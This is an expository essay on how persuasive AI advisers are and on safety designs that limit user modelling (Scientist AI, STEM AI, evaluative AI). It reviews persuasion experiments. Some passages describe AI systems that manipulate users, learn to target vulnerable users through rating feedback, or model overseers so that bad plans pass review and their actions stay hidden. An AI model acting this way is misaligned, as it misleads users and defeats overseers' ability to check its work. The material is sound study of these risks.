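Intent is the hardest condition to apply to an AI system. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, but that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. The chatbot that encouraged dependent users had an incentive to do so, but its stated reasons were mostly benevolent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the designers' aims, the product's purpose, or the effects the designers could have foreseen. Under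 the last test, a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings can hardly claim that it could not foresee the likely effects, now that researchers have published them.

Some researchers avoid these problems by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Nearly all advice would then count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that so would a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn faster, which students may have asked it to do.

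For an adviser, the most important distinction is between influence that depends on a person's error and influence that gives them a reason they can assess. One of the encyclopedia's examples of manipulation is making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. An adviser who shows the grower how often he ignored forecasts of a 30% chance of frost, and how often frost followed, may also make him doubt his judgement. But the grower can check those records against his own, and may reply that he understood the forecasts and was willing to take the risk.

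## How far AI persuasion depends on understanding the individual

In experiments, AI systems change people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information, and telling the systems about the individual as well has usually made them little more persuasive. This gives only limited support to the idea that a system with no model of its users could do little to steer them. Some persuasion does depend on knowing about the individual. For example, a fuel merchant can exploit a grower's faith in smoky fires only if he knows about it.

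### Political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

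The researchers tried three ways of giving a model information about the person:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, in the model's instructions.
- They trained the model on past conversations, about half of which came with the person's opinion, reasons and nine other facts, such as age, education and party.
- They had a second model use the same information to choose the reply most likely to persuade this person.

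On average, personalization moved people by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | 2.32 |
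| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The second model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply was likely to change someone's view. Without the personal details, it was close to a population-level model, though it also used what the person had said so far. It helped commercial models less, adding about 0.6 points.

An AI without a profile could still learn about people by talking to them, but this doesn't seem to explain why it is persuasive. Models instructed to draw out people's views before arguing were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, and so were models instructed to appeal to people's moral values.

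Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion that the researchers' changes produced.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. A fact-checking model rated 81% of claims accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate when told to use facts and evidence, at 56% compared with 70% in one study and 72% compared with 82% in another. But the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

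### Persuasion at human speed

The link between claims and persuasion could have some other cause, and limiting how much a model says would help test this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with champion debaters. The debaters had researched the issues and could earn bonuses for persuading people, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

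The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters'. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had since practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Human persuaders were no more persuasive in conversations where they said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or careful listening than in those where they relied on facts.

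People could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. An AI adviser could therefore mislead people without knowing anything about them.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how well different approaches changed attitudes and how well they changed behaviour. In one of its studies, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. Information may change behaviour more when it concerns the action itself. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 told people what a donation to Save the Children would achieve and raised their donations by 21 pence out of a possible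 £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

### A game that requires theory of mind

These experiments show that information about a person adds little, but they don't show whether the AI used theory of mind during the conversation. Moore and colleagues tested this with a game from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal would affect three things, while the target knows only five of the nine effects. As in Bayesian persuasion, the persuader can win by choosing which facts to reveal.

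In one game about AI policy, the target values safety, fast development and public trust, and initially prefers proposal C. The persuader wants proposal A. The target does not know that A would speed up development, that C would reduce safety, or that B would speed up development and increase trust. The target switches to A if the persuader reveals only the facts about A and C, but chooses B if the persuader also reveals the facts about B. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of games.

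The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half of the conditions, and had to ask in the others. The researchers used three kinds of target. The first was a "rational bot", a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. The second was people playing the bot's role with values the researchers had assigned, and the third was people choosing according to their own values. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

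| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values shown | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Rational bot | People | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | OpenAI's o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | OpenAI's o3 | 94% | 43% |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |

o3 did far better than human persuaders at persuading the bot when it was shown what the bot knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out. When this information was hidden, human persuaders asked about six questions per game and revealed two or three facts, while o3 asked fewer questions and revealed about five. In one game, o3 praised a proposal three times for speeding up AI development and increasing public trust before it learned that the bot disliked both.

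Yet o3 outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people, although its lead was significant only when it had access to what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at persuasion without being good at planning with theory of mind.

1. To beat the bot reliably in the hidden condition, a persuader has to find out what it knows and wants, then work out which facts will change its choice. o3 showed no sign of being able to do this.
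2. In the hidden condition with people who had assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game but still succeeded 51% of the time.
3. The facts that o3 revealed in those games would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Something other than well-chosen facts must therefore have moved people.

People weren't simply easier to fool than the bot, since those with assigned values chose as well as the bot would have, or better, in practically every game. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, but a person could switch to please the persuader and be no worse off. People also volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 had less need to ask. When people used their own values instead of assigned ones, a persuader could also try to change those values. For example, in one conversation o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

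The evidence that o3 lacks theory of mind is weaker than the evidence that it can persuade without theory of mind. Moore and colleagues point out that o3 may have failed against the bot because it plans poorly over several steps, or because the bot was so unhelpful. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games with people, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the target's own values. This left small samples, and the 94% figure is based on only 18 games. Seeing people's own values made a large difference to o3's results, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed these exclusions.

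### Newer models

Models released after OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, may be better at this kind of planning. In the tests by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 was about as good at producing false beliefs in simulated characters as at answering questions about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to produce the beliefs as when it had to answer questions.

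But in these tasks the model directs the characters' movements and knows what each of them has seen, as in the games where o3 could see what the target knew and already did well. The tasks don't test whether a newer model would ask a stranger the right questions. Asking them is probably still a weakness, since even the best model in the simulated-phone test failed to ask for many of the details it needed.

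### Debates with a demographic profile

The best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents had a profile listing the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

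When GPT-4 had a profile of the person it was debating, the odds that the person moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no profile, a significant difference. When GPT-4 had no profile, the odds were 22% higher, which was not significant. Human opponents did no better with a profile than without.

Salvi and colleagues first reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the profile (p = 0.04), but their *Author Correction* (September 2026) changed the figure to 0.07. The experiment was too small to show whether the profile helped. Their best estimate is that it raised the odds by 49%, but the data fit anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling.

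A profile might matter more in a debate like this than in the longer political conversations. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't overwhelm people with facts, and choosing the right argument may have helped more.

Other experiments with profiles also give mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Appeals matched to the recipient's profile raised more money than general appeals in only one study, while mismatched appeals did worse than general ones in both. An AI that guesses wrongly about someone may therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't tailor its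 message.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories seem to be a stronger case for knowing the person, because believers often resist general corrections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against what each person had written. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later.

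The AI might have succeeded because of its facts, its friendly manner, its apparent neutrality or the conversation itself. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time in two experiments with a total of 2,193 people. The table shows how many points belief fell on a 0-to-100 scale in the first experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
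|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| People know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI and the person hold a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other features may still matter somewhat. Shorter answers did not make the AI less persuasive in this experiment, though it still made about 18 factual claims per conversation when answering briefly.

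In the second experiment, a single message from the AI lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else. After adjustment for people's initial beliefs, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. The AI could therefore achieve most of the effect without adapting to people's reactions.

But every version, including the single message, responded to the theory and the reasons the person had given. The experiments show that facts matter, but they do not show what would happen if the AI did not know which facts the person needed.

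Costello, Rabb and colleagues come closer to testing this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). They recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some talked with an AI about their own theory, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked with an AI about something else.

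The conversation about people's own theories lowered their belief by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study, compared with the unrelated conversation. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list lowered belief by only about one point. Some people thought the shooting at Trump was staged, while others thought Democratic operatives had planned it. Evidence against one theory does little to answer the other, and a list of facts may not answer either.

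The list also lacked the AI's arguments, and people couldn't ask it questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the person's theory. The Trump study shows that the AI can persuade people with few facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman at the time, and the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown and asked people what evidence would support their suspicions.

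### What the AI needs to know

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they gave the AI different kinds of information.

| What the AI knew | Experiment | What the knowledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | Debates | Uncertain |
| Opinion and reasons, in some cases with demographic facts | Political conversations | 0.43 points |
| Which facts the target lacked, and what they valued | Proposal game | A great deal against the bot; uncertain with people |
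| The theory the person believed, and why | Conspiracy conversations | Probably several points, but no experiment has isolated it |

Demographic facts are a poor guide to what would change someone's mind. Two growers of the same age, education and politics may disagree about whether a hollow is warm, and only the one who thinks it is warm needs to hear that cold air collects there.

It is more surprising that people's own reasons added so little in the political conversations. The AI without this information may have picked up the same reasons as it talked. People may also have a limited number of common reasons for opposing, say, a new tax, so an AI that makes 25 factual claims will probably address most of them anyway. Conspiracy theories vary much more, so an AI that does not know which one a person believes can hardly begin to argue against it. MIT Sloan quotes Pennycook as saying that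 evidence matters as long as it relates to what people believe.

The AI didn't have to infer these beliefs, because people had written them down. If it responds only to what they wrote, its reply is still impersonal analysis, even though it seems to fit the person closely. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that only aimed to inform people worked as well as one that aimed to persuade them. An AI that answers questions without modeling its users could therefore have much the same effect on anyone who explains what they believe. This is good when it corrects a false belief, but it could also mislead people if its facts were wrong.

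### Why a small average effect may not last

Personalization makes AI only slightly more persuasive on average, so withholding personal information from an AI would leave most of its persuasive power intact. But a small average gain doesn't show that personal information is harmless.

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If a profile made an AI 20 points more persuasive with 2% of users and made no difference to the rest, the average would rise by 0.4 points, about as much as it did in the political conversations. There is no evidence that this happened in those conversations, but in the simulations of training on user feedback, models learned to target a vulnerable 2% of users.

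The experiments also gave the AI little information about each person, usually one short conversation and a few facts, some of them irrelevant to the question. Information relevant to the decision may be more useful, as it was when an AI argued for a ranking of stocks. In the proposal game, o3 was better than people at using knowledge of the bot but worse at obtaining it. A system that has talked with someone for a year may already have such knowledge of them.

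Researchers are already designing AI systems to collect information about the people they try to persuade. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI persuader that talks with the same person repeatedly over several years and records how much the person trusts it, which strategies have worked and what concessions have been made. People may also reveal more to a system that remembers them. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of personal information in people's messages rose in every group, but faster when the AI had notes on earlier conversations. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and people did not report confiding more in that AI.

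Five days is also too short to show how far such a system could change firmly held views. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few conversations are unlikely to change such views, and that researchers may need to study many conversations over a long time.

The effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chatbot that someone consults every day could repeat its arguments before their effect wears off, and could learn which ones to repeat.

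## AI designs that give only impersonal analysis

An AI system could not learn which arguments work on a particular person if it never modelled people, or if its training ignored how they reacted. Researchers have proposed several designs that limit an AI adviser in ways like these, though the designs differ in what they restrict. Most of these researchers were worried about powerful systems deceiving the people in charge of them.

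| Design | What it restricts | May the system model people? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviorist genie | How detailed its models of minds can be | Only in approved ways |
| STEM AI | Which subjects it studies | No |
| Scientist AI | What its training rewards | Yes |
| Evaluative AI | What it tells the user | Not specified |

### Systems that may not study people

In the Arbital article *Behaviorist genie*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an AI that carries out limited tasks on request (a "genie") and is not allowed to model minds in more detail than its designers have approved. Such a system could be extremely good at physics and engineering while knowing very little about its users.

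Yudkowsky suggests two ways to build an AI that gives only impersonal analysis. The system could detect when a problem is about to require modeling someone's mind, and switch to an approved kind of model. Or its designers could use only algorithms they understand, and have people approve each new subject before the system studies it. The second approach would take constant vigilance, because a system that tried to model people in a new way every second would overwhelm anyone checking each request.

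Either way, somebody has to recognize every problem that involves people, even indirectly. Even a frost forecast can involve them. If many growers in a valley run wind machines, the machines can warm the air near the ground, so tonight's low depends partly on how many growers expect a frost. An approved model might assume that a fixed share of growers switch on their machines whenever frost is forecast, without representing what any of them believes.

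Yudkowsky calls the restriction very severe because it rules out obvious ways of teaching the system what people value. A commenter on the page doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness. The commenter also argues that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way.

STEM AI goes further. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes how developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and examine its internal workings to make sure that it represents nothing else. Hubinger points out that this might not be enough, because the model could build other models that do represent the outside world.

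Hubinger expects that STEM AI could still bring huge benefits, such as cures for major illnesses. But it is the only one of the 11 proposals he reviews that could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. It might therefore speed up the development of dangerous AI without making it any safer.

If STEM AI advised growers, it could work out how cold a hollow will get and explain why. But the rule excludes even a population-level model of readers, so it could not learn how they misunderstand percentages, and somebody else would have to turn its answers into a bulletin.

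### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have very limited means of acting and no goals of its own. It would be allowed to model people as well as it can. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

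The predictor would need to understand people and other agents, because one of its jobs would be to check AI systems that do have goals. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would first estimate what the patch would do.

A team led by Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero has since worked out how to train such a predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) sets two main requirements.

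Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and so may pick up the aims of the people who wrote it. The LawZero team would instead record most text in the training data as somebody's claim. "Hollows stay warm" would become "a grower wrote that hollows stay warm", and the predictor would have to estimate from all its evidence whether the claim is true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that if the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, a predictor trained this way would mainly learn more about the people who make them. The method therefore teaches the system a lot about what people believe.

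Second, training must not depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. A chatbot trained on a grower's ratings or behaviour could learn that forecasting a 60% chance of frost gets him to run his sprinklers when forecasting 30% does not. The predictor might also have learned this about him, but its training rewards it only for fitting a fixed set of data, so "60%" is a wrong answer when the chance is 30%.

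Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training will accidentally produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups whose members fit the training target about equally well, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 10, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100,000.

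They argue that R is small because a predictor could cause a complicated disaster only by underestimating the danger in many answers that fit together, which would rarely happen by accident. They argue that C is small because training never rewards such a pattern. These arguments are plausible, but they are not part of the proof. The paper also describes what the conversion of training text must achieve, but it doesn't give a finished method.

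The guarantee does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor. The company that rents out frost equipment could ask how a grower would react to each possible warning, get truthful answers, and send him the most profitable warning. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues recognized this kind of danger, noting that anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Bengio now believes that developers can build a capable agent from the predictor without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

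### When an answer changes the outcome

Even a predictor with no goals can be unable to give a correct answer when people act on its predictions. Suppose the chance of frost is 30% and a grower asks, "How likely am I to lose my crop tonight?" If the answer is 20% or more, he protects the crop and the risk falls to zero, so the answer was too high. If the answer is lower, he does nothing and the risk is 30%, so the answer was too low.

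Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor estimate the consequences of each possible answer. A separate program, which people can inspect, would then choose an answer that would be accurate once given or, if there is none, one that comes close. The closest answer here is just under 20%, about 10 points below the resulting risk of 30%, while any answer of 20% or more is at least 20 points above the resulting risk of zero. The program would therefore choose an answer that leaves the crop unprotected, at an average cost of 3,000 instead of 2,000.

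The adviser can avoid the problem by saying instead, "If you do nothing, the chance of losing your crop is 30%." This is true however the grower reacts, so the adviser doesn't need to predict his reaction. The remedy in the 2025 proposal is to predict what would happen in an imagined world where the system has no influence. That prediction would also be 30% if the grower would have done nothing without the system's influence.

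### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. The system may help the user rule out unlikely options or think of new ones. The user then chooses an option to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures each piece of evidence x by how much it favours a hypothesis h over the alternatives:

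weight of evidence = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

Suppose the sky is clear on 90% of frosty nights and 20% of other nights. A clear sky then multiplies the odds of frost by 4.5, so its weight is positive. If strong wind blows on 10% of frosty nights and 40% of others, it divides the odds by four, so its weight is negative. If 30% of nights are frosty, a clear and windy night has about a 33% chance of frost, assuming the two clues are independent. A grower who asked about frost would see one clue in favour and one against, and make up his own mind.

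This is impersonal analysis because anyone who asks about the same option gets the same evidence. It could also correct some mistakes without a user model. A grower who thinks his orchard is safe from frost, though it lies in a hollow, could ask for the evidence on "no frost in my orchard" and read that cold air collects in hollows. This could work even if he didn't suspect he was wrong, as long as he read the evidence against his view.

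Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence, without being told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against each price.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence on every option |
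|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw the evidence on every option had significantly lower error than either of the other groups, and took no longer. But the researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. At the rates in the table, recommendations would probably have led to more correct choices if the AI had been right more than about three-quarters of the time.

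Evidence can also mislead people even without a recommendation. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to a medium price when the correct answer was high, and everyone who saw the evidence on every option chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. They could earn up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative version showed the evidence for and against only when participants clicked on it, and they used it superficially. This version is closer to Miller's idea than the one that displayed everything, so the result is discouraging for the grower who needs to read about hollows.

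In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. In their experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some explored evidence without a recommendation, and three groups got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with a standard statistic that falls as people become readier to say yes. It was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower for these groups than for people with no help. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, the difference was 0.09 and not significant. This group also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who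 got only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but becoming more willing to accept a theme was not necessarily a mistake, because people without help were very reluctant to accept one. The grower should act on weaker evidence of frost than his neighbour, because his neighbour's protection costs more. If a recommendation makes both of them more willing to act, it may help one and harm the other, and this would not show up in average accuracy.

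### The case against modelling people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives general reasons for keeping models of people out of advanced AI. In their example, developers want a very capable system to design a new city's transit network. They are not certain that the system is safe, so they first test it on invented cities. Its plans look reasonable and come with supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the developers have more reason to trust these plans if the system does not model people.

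1. Reviewers cannot directly see whether a plan is good. They can see only whether it looks good to them.
2. A system that knows about transport but not about people has little idea how to make a bad plan look good. If its plan looks good, the plan probably is good.
3. A system that models people can also win approval by giving reviewers what they like to see.
4. If an attractive bad plan is easier to produce than a good one, the system may produce the bad one.
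5. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality when the system models people.

Suppose that half of all plans are good and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If a system that knows nothing about people gets 10% of its bad plans approved, 90% of the approved plans are good. That share falls to 60% if the system knows what reviewers look for and gets 60% of its bad plans approved. The reviewers are just as careful in the second case, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a plan is good.

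Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's mark is better evidence of what she knows if she studied the subject than if she studied past papers. They concede that some of the problem remains even when a system knows nothing about people. If developers keep adjusting the system until its plans pass review, they may end up with a version whose faults the reviewers cannot see. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because it occurs only when people review the plans.

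The argument matters less where people can check results instead of relying on their impressions. Understanding growers perfectly will not improve a forecaster's record over 100 nights if frost comes when he said it would not. A city, however, can check the results of a transit network only after paying for it.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that if developers misunderstand their own design or make a programming mistake, the very worst results are more likely when the system knows a lot about people. In their simplest example, a mistake reverses the sign of the system's goal. A program meant to solve puzzles would then fail to solve them, whereas one meant to give people what they want would work to give them the opposite. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing, because the system could predict what its overseers would overlook.

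They also briefly raise three other concerns. Somebody could try to control a system that cares about what people value by threatening those things. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that models them may be slightly more likely to develop parts that pursue their own goals.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not think these arguments settle the matter, and they list several difficulties. The most serious is usefulness, because people would have to turn what they want into tasks the system can carry out without knowing anything about them, such as "find the cheaper choice, given these costs and a 30% chance of frost" rather than "help me decide what to do about my orchard." Written instructions also tend to leave out things people care about, which is one reason developers want AI systems to work out what users mean. For some jobs,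 a system that models people may do better.

### Garrabrant and Shah

By 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, his main reason for avoiding models of people had changed. He thought that overseers who examined a system's internal workings might one day be able to tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. He therefore thought a ban on all modelling of people would be much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

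Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about detecting it. He also argued that how much a system needs to model people depends mainly on its task. A system that does physics needs to know little about people even if they train it, while one that works in sales needs to know a lot.

The two men agreed that people may reveal little about themselves if they judge only a system's results, but that the system will learn how people think if they also judge its reasoning, as many safety plans require. Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed that such supervision might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a marketing system only about 1% more.

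Each approach has a danger. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in ways people can't follow, while a system that people guide learns about the people who are supposed to oversee it. Garrabrant was not sure which danger was greater, and he wanted researchers to work on both because no existing plan satisfied him.

Neither man expected the approach without models of people to succeed. Shah thought building AI with close human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He accepted that a system somewhat more intelligent than people might be safer if it knew little about them. But he thought a far more intelligent one could learn about them quickly if it had a reason to, and he would then fear it more than a system trained under supervision.

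Their disagreement was about powerful systems that might escape human control, so it has less bearing on an ordinary frost forecast. Shah's point about tasks is still useful because advice covers a wide range of them, from estimating the chance of frost, which is close to physics, to persuading a reluctant grower to get out of bed at 2 a.m.

### How information about people gets in

Few advisers could know nothing about people. As *Thoughts on Human Models* points out, even the transit task reveals something about them, because people will ride the trains. Station spacing shows how far passengers are willing to walk, and the timetable shows when they work. Puzzles can also reveal something about their designers.

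A chatbot trained on text can form a model of its user from the conversation, without being given a profile. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues found estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the internal activity of a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 2 model. When they altered these estimates, the chatbot's answers changed, so it was using them.

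Human feedback is a third source of user models. Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings learned to recognize the few who would reward bad advice, so a system can model its users even if its developer leaves out personal profiles.

Developers could try to hide information about people from the AI. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a system that people train by judging its answers to questions. Such a system might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering truthfully. Knowing very little about people would make that prediction harder, so the system might learn to be truthful instead. But Christiano doubted that developers could hide enough, because anything people have made carries some information about how they think.

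A forecasting program that learns only from weather records is probably as close as an adviser can get to the ideal of impersonal analysis. Its forecasts are scored against thermometer readings, and its training data contains no text, so it cannot understand a grower's question.

### Hiding a user model

A system that gives everyone the same answer may still have a user model, and users cannot tell whether it does by comparing their answers. The weather program gives every grower the same forecast because it knows nothing about them. Scientist AI might give them all the same forecast while knowing a great deal about them, because its training never rewarded it for influencing them. A chatbot might have a detailed picture of each user but not use it in its answers because it was instructed not to.

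When something goes wrong, these designs differ in how quickly they could begin to tailor advice. The chatbot can do so as soon as someone changes its instructions. Someone who controls Scientist AI could do much the same by asking it how people will react. The weather program would first have to learn about people.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of Scientist AI could be safe if users could ask only whether factual statements are true, and could not ask how people or other agents would behave. The system would still have its knowledge of people, but the public could not use that knowledge. This would stop an outsider, but not the operator, from asking how to frighten a particular grower.

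The safety check in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also needs a model of the user. The paper gives the example of someone who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely the answer is to lead to harm, compared with giving no answer. The result is 30%, so the system withholds the 55% figure. To make the harm estimate, the system has to predict what the person, or people who ask such questions, would do with the information.

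Identical answers can also bias everyone who reads them, as Li and Yin's altered explanations did. An evaluative system could do this by always listing the most persuasive evidence for one option first. To rule this out, somebody would have to check how the system chooses and orders its evidence, as well as whether its answers vary from person to person.

If a system already has a user model, the surest way to keep it from modelling a particular grower is to give it no information about him. His agronomist could ask for the chance of frost at the orchard's location and altitude without revealing his age, worries or way of speaking. She would then have to use her own model of him to decide what to tell him.

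## Allowing a user model but limiting what it may change

Many people will tell an AI adviser about themselves, and some of what they say will help it explain things to them. Designers can try to let the adviser use this information to explain things but not to steer people. Each safeguard below catches some kinds of steering and misses others.

### Fixing the conclusion first

One approach divides the work between two programs, a calculator and a writer. The calculator receives the forecast and other relevant facts, such as the grower's costs, and works out a recommendation. The writer uses the user model to turn that recommendation into a message. It may choose the words, examples and order, but it may not change the 30% chance of frost or the advice to run the sprinklers. A third program can check that both are unchanged before the grower sees the message.

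The calculator needs the costs because the grower and his neighbour should get different recommendations. It doesn't need the grower's age, his worries or his belief that the hollow is warm, so it never receives them.

Two sample answers from OpenAI illustrate how a user model might change the presentation of advice but not its substance. According to Rahman and colleagues, the company launched a personal finance feature for ChatGPT in June 2026 with two answers to the same request about saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but one used the person's location and salary to present the advice. The samples don't show whether ChatGPT chooses its advice before it uses the profile.

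If the user model could not change the conclusion, an adviser could not raise a risk to "60%" for the man who halves the risks he hears, or lower the figure to comfort a worried grower. This limit would also prevent a user's mistaken opinions from changing the answer to a factual question, which they did when GPT-5.2 relied on notes from earlier chats.

But the writer could still leave something out, such as the warning that smoky fires don't protect the crop. The calculator could prevent this by listing facts that every message must include, but its designers would have to know that some growers believe these fires work.

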